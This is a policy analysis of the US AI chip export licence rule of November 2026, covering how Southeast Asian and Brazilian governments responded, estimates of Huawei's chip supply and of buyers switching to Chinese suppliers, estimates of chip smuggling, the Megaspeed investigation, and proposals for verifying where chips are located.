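Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures on 27 November: a common position across ministries, stronger safeguards against misuse, and talks with Washington about licences. She urged data centres to find out "who their customers are and what they are using computing resources for", according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). She also reassured the public that recommender systems fall outside the rule, which is only partly true. The exemption covers computing rented to Chinese companies, so an Indonesian online shop that wants to own advanced chips for its recommendations still needs a licence.

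Jacob Helberg of the US State Department replied on 1 December that he looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore on secure exports, but that only trusted partners would keep their access (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)). The Indonesian government was still studying the rule's effects the next day, according to Liputan6's *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi* (2026).

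Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators within two days that they should comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). By December Malaysia had told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed and six related companies that the United States had blacklisted. Johari wanted a list of Nvidia's customers in return. He asked parliament how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News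 International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other investors from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, but the November rule covers chips sent there, so his answer did not settle how Malaysia will treat Chinese customers of its data centres. He defended the American conditions by saying Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its electronics industry.

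Brazilian officials were assessing the rule's impact a day after its release, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazilian commentators mainly asked why their country was on the list. BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion in Brazil, Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre.

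The rule could affect a supercomputer for which the Brazilian government has budgeted R$959 million (less than $200 million). The machine may need thousands of accelerators, and public buyers are not exempt from the licence requirement. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the government moved the choice of supplier from 8 October to 4 November. It did so before the rule existed, so the rule did not cause that delay.

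Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* that Serpro has also finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating to install it. The news came less than three weeks after the rule, but Huawei had already won a large project with the Brazilian government.

It is unclear how the Thai government responded, but Thai buyers were among those affected by the most concrete change to projects so far, which came from Nvidia. By 26 November, Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that Nvidia was not letting them ship server orders there, according to a Financial Times report cited by Antara News. The rule allows such shipments with a licence, so Nvidia seems to have gone further than the law required. Nobody outside the company knew whether the halt was temporary. Buyers face this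 risk separately from licensing, because a government can negotiate with BIS and still find that the manufacturer will not deliver.

### A French developer that wanted its own chips

Mistral, the French model developer, could rent computing power from American clouds, and it already sold its models through Microsoft's. In June 2025 it announced Mistral Compute, a service that would run on 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre south of Paris. Mistral would operate the system itself and rent part of it to European customers who did not want an American provider. It could not choose a European chip of similar power because none existed.

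The arrangement gives a French hospital a European contract, a European model and an operator under European law. The hospital's supplier, Mistral, still depends on Nvidia for replacement chips and is still subject to American re-export rules. Mistral accepted that dependence in exchange for control over the rest of the system. Malaysia is on the November list and France is not, so a Malaysian company that copied the plan today would need a licence that Mistral does not need.

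### Five ways to get computing power

A country without its own accelerators has roughly five choices.

| Choice | Cost | Speed | Licence risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned cloud | Low at first, high with heavy use | Fast where capacity exists | Low, since American owners are exempt in the five countries | Weak: the owner sets prices and can end the service |
| Locally owned American chips | High at first, lower per hour if busy | Slower, especially with a licence | High in the five countries, lower in India or France | Strong over installed chips, weak over replacements |
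| Chinese systems | Often cheaper | Depends on Huawei's supply | Possible US penalties for using Ascend chips | Strong if the buyer owns the system, but with a Chinese supplier |
| A mix | Highest, because some work is done twice | The first part can start early | Spread across suppliers | Best bargaining position, if the country has enough engineers |
| Waiting | Nothing now, but the benefits come later | None | Rules may ease or tighten | Keeps every choice open |

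Whether to rent or own depends mostly on how busy the chips will be. Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000 installed and $5,000 a year to run, lasts four years, and would otherwise rent for $3 an hour. Owning it is cheaper if the buyer uses it for more than

$$\frac{\$50{,}000 + 4 \times \$5{,}000}{\$3} \approx 23{,}300 \text{ hours}$$

which is about two-thirds of the 35,040 hours in four years. A national research centre with a queue of users could manage that. A ministry whose staff ask questions during office hours probably could not, and would be paying extra for control.

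Chinese prices complicate the comparison. C-Level Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud services cost 40% less in Brazil, while American providers are raising their prices. That discount would pay for a lot of software rewriting, but it would not help a buyer whose bank fears American penalties.

A country that mixes suppliers, as Malaysia does, has to staff two systems. A cheaper safeguard is to rent most computing from an American cloud provider, keep copies of the data and an open-weight model, and own just enough chips to run essential services if the contract ends. Waiting to buy suits countries that do not yet know what they want AI to do. Each generation of chips is much faster than the last, so a late buyer gets better hardware, but its engineers and public services start years behind.

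### The exporters' reply

American officials answer that no country can make the whole stack. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for anyone, and that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. The cost of chipmaking supports his first point. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on its factories and related facilities in Arizona, more than 130 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, and those factories will still need ASML's machines from the Netherlands. A poor country that insisted on domestic chips would get worse computing at a higher price and have less money for schools or hospitals that might use it.

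Shared standards also have benefits. An engineer in Jakarta who learns Nvidia's tools can work almost anywhere, and an Indonesian hospital can use software that others have already written and tested. If many countries accept the same security checks, a small local company can sell abroad without repeating them in every market.

Most buyers disagree with exporters mainly about what happens after the sale. India and Mistral both bought American chips when they could have waited, and neither tried to build everything itself. But a government that accepts Nvidia's chips may still want a promise that it can replace them in 2030, or a contract that gives it six months to move its data before a service ends. The US government could offer the promise through long-term licences, and cloud companies could offer the contract now. Either would cost far less than a second national AI system.

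## Whether restrictions push countries towards Chinese suppliers

David Sacks and Jensen Huang argue that when a foreign buyer can't get American chips, Huawei wins the order. Their opponents doubt that Huawei has enough chips to sell. Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether a country buys Chinese chips, rents computing elsewhere or makes do with less when the United States blocks, delays or limits its purchases of American ones.

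The answer can be expressed as a ratio:

$$\text{substitution rate} = \frac{\text{Chinese computing bought because of the restriction}}{\text{American computing refused}}$$

Suppose the United States blocks a country from buying 10,000 H100s. The country buys Huawei chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s, rents the equivalent of 4,000 from a neighbour and goes without the rest. The substitution rate is 10%, because Huawei chips replaced 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s. If the country would have bought half of those Huawei chips anyway because they were cheap, the rate is only 5%.

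Sales figures aren't enough to calculate this ratio. While chips are scarce, losing a market barely affects Nvidia's revenue, and Huawei's sales are rising mainly because of demand inside China. Invoices don't reliably show where chips end up, as Singapore's 22% share of Nvidia's revenue showed, and rented computing counts as a sale in the country that hosts the data centre. Most importantly, sales records don't show what buyers would have done without the restriction.

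### How many chips Huawei can make

The evidence is better on supply, which limits how far countries can switch to Chinese chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached the figure by adding up the memory available for each type of chip, because memory is Huawei's scarcest component.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Computing power of each, in H100s | Source of the memory |
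|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | Foreign stockpile and smuggled memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | Three-quarters Chinese, the rest smuggled |

Together these chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce this year. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's total would be 6% of Nvidia's. The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which the researchers inferred from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and call "highly speculative".

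Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes a deliberately generous 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and still estimates only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress's range, which David Feith gave the Senate, is lower, at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 140,000 to 550,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision used to compare the chips. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate may come from the 950PR, which doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei's other chips.

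Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If it sold 1.5 million chips, that would be only about $8,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. Either the other chips are very cheap or Huawei will sell fewer chips this year than it makes.

Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output have risen over time. In 2025 Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) across the Ascend line, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Each 910C or 950 contains two processor dies, so 1.6 million would have been enough for about 800,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* correctly predicted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC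 would stop being the main bottleneck.

Huawei's chip output may not keep rising smoothly. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026, and with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Huawei is also slow to fill new orders. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to manufacture, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. If the United States refused a buyer an export licence, Huawei could fill the order quickly only by taking chips from another customer.

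### What a buyer gets from one Ascend chip

Huawei's 950DT does half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed at 4-bit precision is less than a sixth of that of Nvidia's B300. The gap in memory speed is smaller, at 4 terabytes a second against the B300's 8. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

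Foreign buyers want chips for different purposes. Training a large model depends mostly on arithmetic speed, so Huawei's chips would be a poor choice for a company that wants to compete with the leading AI developers. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, so Huawei's Ascend systems could be a sensible purchase for a ministry that wants to run one for its staff.

The ministry would still have to work with CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and the 950 supports a style of programming closer to Nvidia's. But there is little public data on how well these chips perform in daily use, and software can greatly affect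 performance. On one Nvidia system, changing only the program that serves the model raised output nearly fivefold.

The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. Nvidia is improving faster, so its lead in peak speed should widen to about 17.5 times next year. A ministry with modest needs may not care, as long as the new Ascend is good enough for its work.

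### Exportable supply against one large project

No public estimate covers how many accelerators China could export, so any figure has to rest on an assumption. Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80% of China's production of AI computing power, which makes the national total about 1.1 million H100s. Suppose Chinese companies exported a tenth of it:

$$\frac{880{,}000}{0.80} \times 0.10 = 110{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

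That is probably generous, given the shortage at home.

Now take the first gigawatt of the American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator it has room for 500,000 chips. If they were all B200s, each with a TPP of 36,000, their computing power would equal

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{36{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 1.14 \text{ million H100s}$$

China's entire chip output for 2026 would almost fill this site, and the assumed exports would fill about a tenth of it. If a government were refused that many chips, it could not replace them with Chinese ones in 2026.

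Small government systems need far fewer chips. Huawei's offer to Egypt of 2,008 chips is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, even if all of them are from the 950 series. The same exports, equivalent to 110,000 H100s, would supply more than 100 such systems. Huawei's chip shortage therefore protects American companies from losing much computing business, but Huawei could still sell to dozens of ministries. Those sales could undermine the American programme's goal of reducing dependence on Chinese technology, even if they were too small to noticeably affect Nvidia's revenue.

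### Malaysia in May 2025

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced a national AI system that would use Huawei's Ascend chips and a DeepSeek model. She said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's hardware by 2026. Six days earlier, BIS had warned about using Ascend chips.

Sacks quickly posted that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule just in time. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The trade ministry said that the project was a private venture by a local company, Skyvast, and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it.

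Sacks's explanation is doubtful because the Diffusion Rule never took effect and would have left Malaysia ample room to build the same system with Nvidia chips. Its national limit would have let Malaysia import about 50,000 H100s over three years. If Teo meant 3,000 individual 910C chips, they would have equalled about 2,400 H100s, or 5% of that limit. Even if each "unit" was a server with eight chips, the total would have been under 40%.

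The Diffusion Rule could also have influenced the project by making American supply look unreliable, though nobody involved has said publicly that it did. The quick retreat suggests that the American warning, or the fear of annoying Washington while it was deciding Malaysia's access to chips, had more effect than the limit.

### What buyers have done since

By late August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers for its Ascend AI chips without completing a known sale. A deal in Egypt would be the first confirmed export, according to Stan. Сизов reported in September that Malaysia, if it went ahead, would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. By early December, no delivery in either country had been publicly confirmed.

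The number of confirmed deployments is probably too low, because buyers that fear American penalties have good reason to keep their purchases secret. Governments negotiating with Washington have a reason to exaggerate their interest in Huawei, so the number of countries reportedly "considering" Ascend chips is probably too high.

Foreign customers can also rent Ascend chips in the cluster that Huawei and its partners built for them in southern China. The service is useful, but as an export industry it is very small. Even if the cluster's whole $150 million budget had been spent on 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would have bought only 7,500 chips, equal to about 3,800 H100s.

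The countries discussed in earlier sections allow a rough comparison.

| Country | US limits when it was choosing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Licences required since 2023, with long delays | Waited and negotiated; no known Ascend purchase |
| India | National limit announced in January 2025, dropped in May | Negotiated and kept buying American chips |
| Egypt | Licences required since 2023 | Private companies chose Nvidia; Huawei's bid to the government was unresolved |
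| Malaysia | No licence requirement for the country until November 2026 | Leaned towards Huawei in September, then planned one Chinese and one American system |
| Brazil | No licence requirement for the country until November 2026 | A state IT company tested Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it |

Malaysia and Brazil came closest to choosing Huawei, but Malaysia did so before it needed licences, and Brazil's tests probably began before then too. The Gulf states, which faced delays for two years, waited for Nvidia. If licensing were the main reason to buy Chinese chips, one would expect the opposite.

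Five cases can't prove much, and each has complications. The Gulf states wanted far more chips than Huawei could supply and had enough money and influence to make waiting worthwhile. Malaysia may have been preparing for controls it expected, since the press had reported in July 2025 that American officials were drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. Wanting a second supplier could also explain some of its interest in Chinese suppliers. Price could explain much of Brazil's interest.

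Britain's Vodafone Business, the African company Cassava Technologies and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric chose Nvidia for a data centre in Egypt within days of President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo. They signed agreements on 8 September for a data centre that will start with 20 megawatts (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). That is enough for about 10,000 accelerators. If they are B200s, the first phase alone would have more than 20 times the computing power in Huawei's bid. But Cassava plans to rent out chips commercially, while the Egyptian government asked for its own systems, so the two projects may serve different customers.

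American diplomacy also affects these results. 凤凰网 reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, reminded Malaysia's prime minister that Malaysia had brought Huawei into a 5G network after first giving the contract to Ericsson, and argued that American companies deserved the same chance in AI. Washington's offer of $50 million was public by 19 November, three days after the new licence requirement, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). Malaysia's interest in Huawei thus brought it American money and an assurance about chips. Other governments may well copy the tactic, whether or not they want Huawei's Ascend chips.

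### Choosing a model and a chip separately

Chinese models have spread abroad far more widely than Chinese chips. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of its downloads over the previous year. Downloads are an imperfect measure because automated systems may fetch the same model thousands of times and some people never use what they download. A study of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, measured actual use and found that Chinese open-weight models went from about 1% of traffic in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so the share among ordinary companies is surely lower.

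Many users of Chinese AI models are American. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. In March 2026, the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. No export control prevented its engineers from running a Chinese model in the United States.

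Governments also mix suppliers. Singapore's national AI programme based a model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen in 2025, after earlier work with Meta's Llama, but the country still depends on American chips. In the Gulf, Chinese companies have sold applications to governments that were waiting for Nvidia's accelerators. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) describes dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many for surveillance or smart cities. The largest with a published value, a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime, was tiny compared with the Gulf's spending on American computing.

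These examples contradict the idea that a country chooses a whole stack when it chooses one layer. A buyer of American chips can easily use a Chinese model. But a buyer of Ascend chips would probably choose a Chinese model too, because Chinese developers are the most likely to have made their models run well on CANN. The withdrawn Malaysian plan paired Ascend chips with a Chinese model. There are too few Ascend systems abroad to test this, but if it is right, American companies that lose a chip sale to Huawei could also lose the chance to supply the model, while winning the sale doesn't guarantee that the buyer will use American products in the layers above.

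Models also provide the clearest evidence that restrictions can cause substitution. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, which Microsoft attributed partly to the service being free. Politics and language also matter, but people without access to American chatbots seem to have turned to a Chinese one. DeepSeek can serve another million users or let them download its model at little cost, whereas Huawei has to manufacture every chip it sells.

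### What would settle the question

Supporters of broad chip sales predict that the November 2026 licence requirement will send customers in the five listed countries to Huawei. Supporters of stricter controls expect most of those customers to apply for licences, wait, or rent computing power from American cloud companies, which can still bring chips into those countries without a licence. They also expect Huawei's exports to depend more on its output than on American rules. Once Huawei has chips to spare, they expect its exports to rise in unlisted countries too.

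For large projects, the evidence as of early December 2026 favours the supporters of controls, because there is no alternative supply. For small government systems, the question is open. Huawei could supply them, and a long wait for a licence might be enough to persuade a ministry already attracted by the price to choose Huawei. Sacks and Huang also warn that early foreign customers would help Huawei improve its software. This effect seems minor for now, since Huawei would learn little from a few thousand chips in Cairo that it isn't already learning from hundreds of thousands in China. It would matter more if Huawei's output grew several times larger.

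The November rule creates a chance to measure the effect. Brazil now needs licences and Chile does not, and the same is true of Indonesia and the Philippines. Researchers could compare how far Huawei's share of new accelerators changes in each group over the next two years. Suppose it rises from 2% to 12% in the listed countries and from 2% to 9% in the others. The estimated effect of listing would be

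$$(12 - 2) - (9 - 2) = 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the other 7 points would reflect Huawei's better supply or lower prices. The comparison would need some care. The United States did not pick the five countries at random, and Nvidia's decision to hold back server orders in four of them could push buyers to Huawei even where BIS was willing to grant a licence.

BIS could answer this more directly from its own files. It knows which customers it has refused, which have waited longest and how many chips each wanted. If it checked which chips those customers were using a year later and published the totals without names, both sides could calculate the rate of switching to Chinese suppliers. A rate of 5% would badly weaken the case that controls push customers to Huawei, while supporters of controls would find it hard to explain away a rate of 50%.

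## Whether chips sold to partner countries end up serving China

A Chinese company can gain access to an accelerator sold to Malaysia or Thailand in three ways. Someone can smuggle it into China, the company's foreign subsidiary can buy it, or its owner can rent it to the company remotely. People often call all three "diversion", but for most of the past four years only smuggling was clearly illegal.

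| Route | Before November 2023 | November 2023 to May 2025 | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending restricted chips to China without a licence | Illegal from October 2022 | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Selling them to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Generally legal | Illegal without a licence | Illegal according to BIS, but lawyers disagreed about most countries | Illegal without a licence |
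| Renting them to Chinese companies from abroad | Generally legal | Generally legal | Generally legal | Above a limit, the data centre's chips need a licence |

Nvidia lawfully sold weaker models such as the H20 in China, so an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre isn't proof of smuggling. Dealers there sell the restricted chips fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade, and this has let journalists count some of them.

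### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS (2025) made the first widely used estimate, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has largely replaced that figure. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, about 480,000 of them in that year alone, with a 90% range for the total of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median total is 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

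Epoch AI estimated the same flow from both ends. At the export end, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then allowed for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form,

$$\text{chips smuggled} = \frac{\text{chips in known cases} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

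Suppose half of the chips in the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is

$$\frac{282{,}000 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 564{,}000$$

The estimate would be about 176,000 with a detection rate of 80% and 1.4 million with a rate of 10%. Epoch AI's own simulation gave a median of 530,000 for this end. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so the researchers based theirs partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

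One of the two simulations estimated sales at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and produced a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents. The researchers then averaged the two simulations.

The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost certain. Epoch AI also borrowed the dealer model from CNAS, so its similar figure for 2024 (169,000 chips) isn't independent confirmation. Just two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list.

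Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap were smuggled servers, sold at the prices in the Super Micro case, they would be equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. Some of the gap may be innocent, because two countries' trade figures seldom match and some goods only pass through a port.

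*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts each, that is about 750,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is lower, at 466,000, but its range includes 750,000. The *No Red Flags* figure is also newer and may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely smuggling routes, and found universities among the buyers. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that some Chinese universities on US blacklists have obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records. This is good evidence that chips reach China despite the controls, but it doesn't establish how many.

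### How much Chinese companies buy and rent abroad

There is no reliable public estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries have bought. The only figure, "hundreds of thousands", came from one unnamed industry source.

Estimates of how much computing power China rents are hardly better. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The big American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, and the upper bound is roughly what Chinese customers could be using after American AI labs have taken their share. Nine million would be more than four times all the AI computing power in China, which is hard to believe given how much Chinese developers complain of a shortage. But even the lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

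Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power (Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025.

A chip rented abroad is less useful to China than one smuggled in, because the operator knows who it bills and can end the service. Nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server. But a Chinese developer training a commercial model may not care where the chips are.

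### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, may have used more than one of these routes. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. According to Grunewald, Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A loan doesn't make Alibaba the parent company, but if investigators found that Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, many of its purchases would have needed a licence.

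In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and located about 86,000 chips but couldn't find another 50,000, which first raised the suspicion of smuggling. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it didn't publish a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

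Accounts also differ on when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because it resisted inspections (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)). Nvidia's general counsel dated the block to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). A block on Nvidia's own sales may not stop deliveries by server makers.

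The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The government confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. Prosecutors made their first public smuggling allegation involving the company on 8 December, in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, used his own companies to hide server orders for Megaspeed and customers in China, and coordinated the shipments to China. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

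Megaspeed's large purchases and Nvidia's failure to find all the chips in its first audit are well documented. No court has yet found that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

The new charges could also lower Epoch AI's estimate. Shao's alleged partners are defendants in the Super Micro case, which Epoch AI had counted separately from Megaspeed. If the Super Micro count already included all of Megaspeed's missing chips, the total for known cases would drop from 282,000 H100 equivalents to about 171,000. The overlap may be much smaller, because Megaspeed had other suppliers.

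Huang, who resigned on 12 November and was back in his post by 23 November, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said he didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

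What Nvidia had reason to suspect also matters legally, so one Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials told it (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

### What prosecutors have proved so far

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The company faces no criminal charge.

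| Case | Alleged or admitted quantity | Outcome by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s reached China | Plea deal |
| Liaw and others, United States | $2.5 billion of servers sent to an intermediary, of which more than $510 million reached China in a few weeks of 2025 | Liaw pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; two defendants are fugitives |
| Earthmade Computer, United States | More than $300 million of servers | Police arrested the owner on 1 October 2026 |
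| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 H100s | The chief executive pleaded not guilty |

The chips in the Hao Global plea deal make up less than 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. The other three cases in the table are still allegations.

*5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, notes that investigators usually reconstruct diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the chips have been running in China for much of their useful life, so even a successful prosecution recovers little of their value, though it may deter future intermediaries.

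### Checking the customer

Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. The Bangkok company that reportedly received the Super Micro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, when all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred. A seller can ask for a power contract before shipping with very little effort, and doing so here would have raised the obvious question of how the company planned to power the servers.

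Customer checks work less well against a buyer with a real data centre and good paperwork, and the seller earns money by accepting the buyer's explanation. Officials can change that incentive by making the seller responsible for what happens to the chips after the sale, as the January 2026 rule on sales to China partly does. Under that rule, licensees must identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). BIS could attach the same conditions to the licences it now requires for Malaysia and Thailand.

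### Locating the chip

The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill still before Congress in early December 2026, would add a check after chips are delivered. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips, and would have required exporters to report chips found in the wrong place.

Timing a chip's replies can show that it isn't in China, but only if a trusted server is close enough. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip in Bangkok, and the reply takes 28 milliseconds because the signal passes through several networks. At 200,000 kilometres a second, the chip could be up to

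$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.028}{2} = 2{,}800 \text{ kilometres}$$

away, and that circle includes much of southern China. A server in Bangkok that gets its reply within 8 milliseconds narrows the distance to 800 kilometres, just short of the Chinese border. The system therefore needs trusted servers in or near every city with many chips, which is cheap compared with the chips themselves.

If the allegations are true, location verification would probably have exposed the Super Micro scheme within weeks. It does not stop Chinese customers from renting chips in Bangkok, and it may not cover the millions of chips already sold. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, could help track some of those, but smugglers will not run it if it is optional.

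### Limiting and reporting remote use

The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would let BIS regulate rentals directly. That would be most useful for chips that no longer need an export licence, such as those installed years ago.

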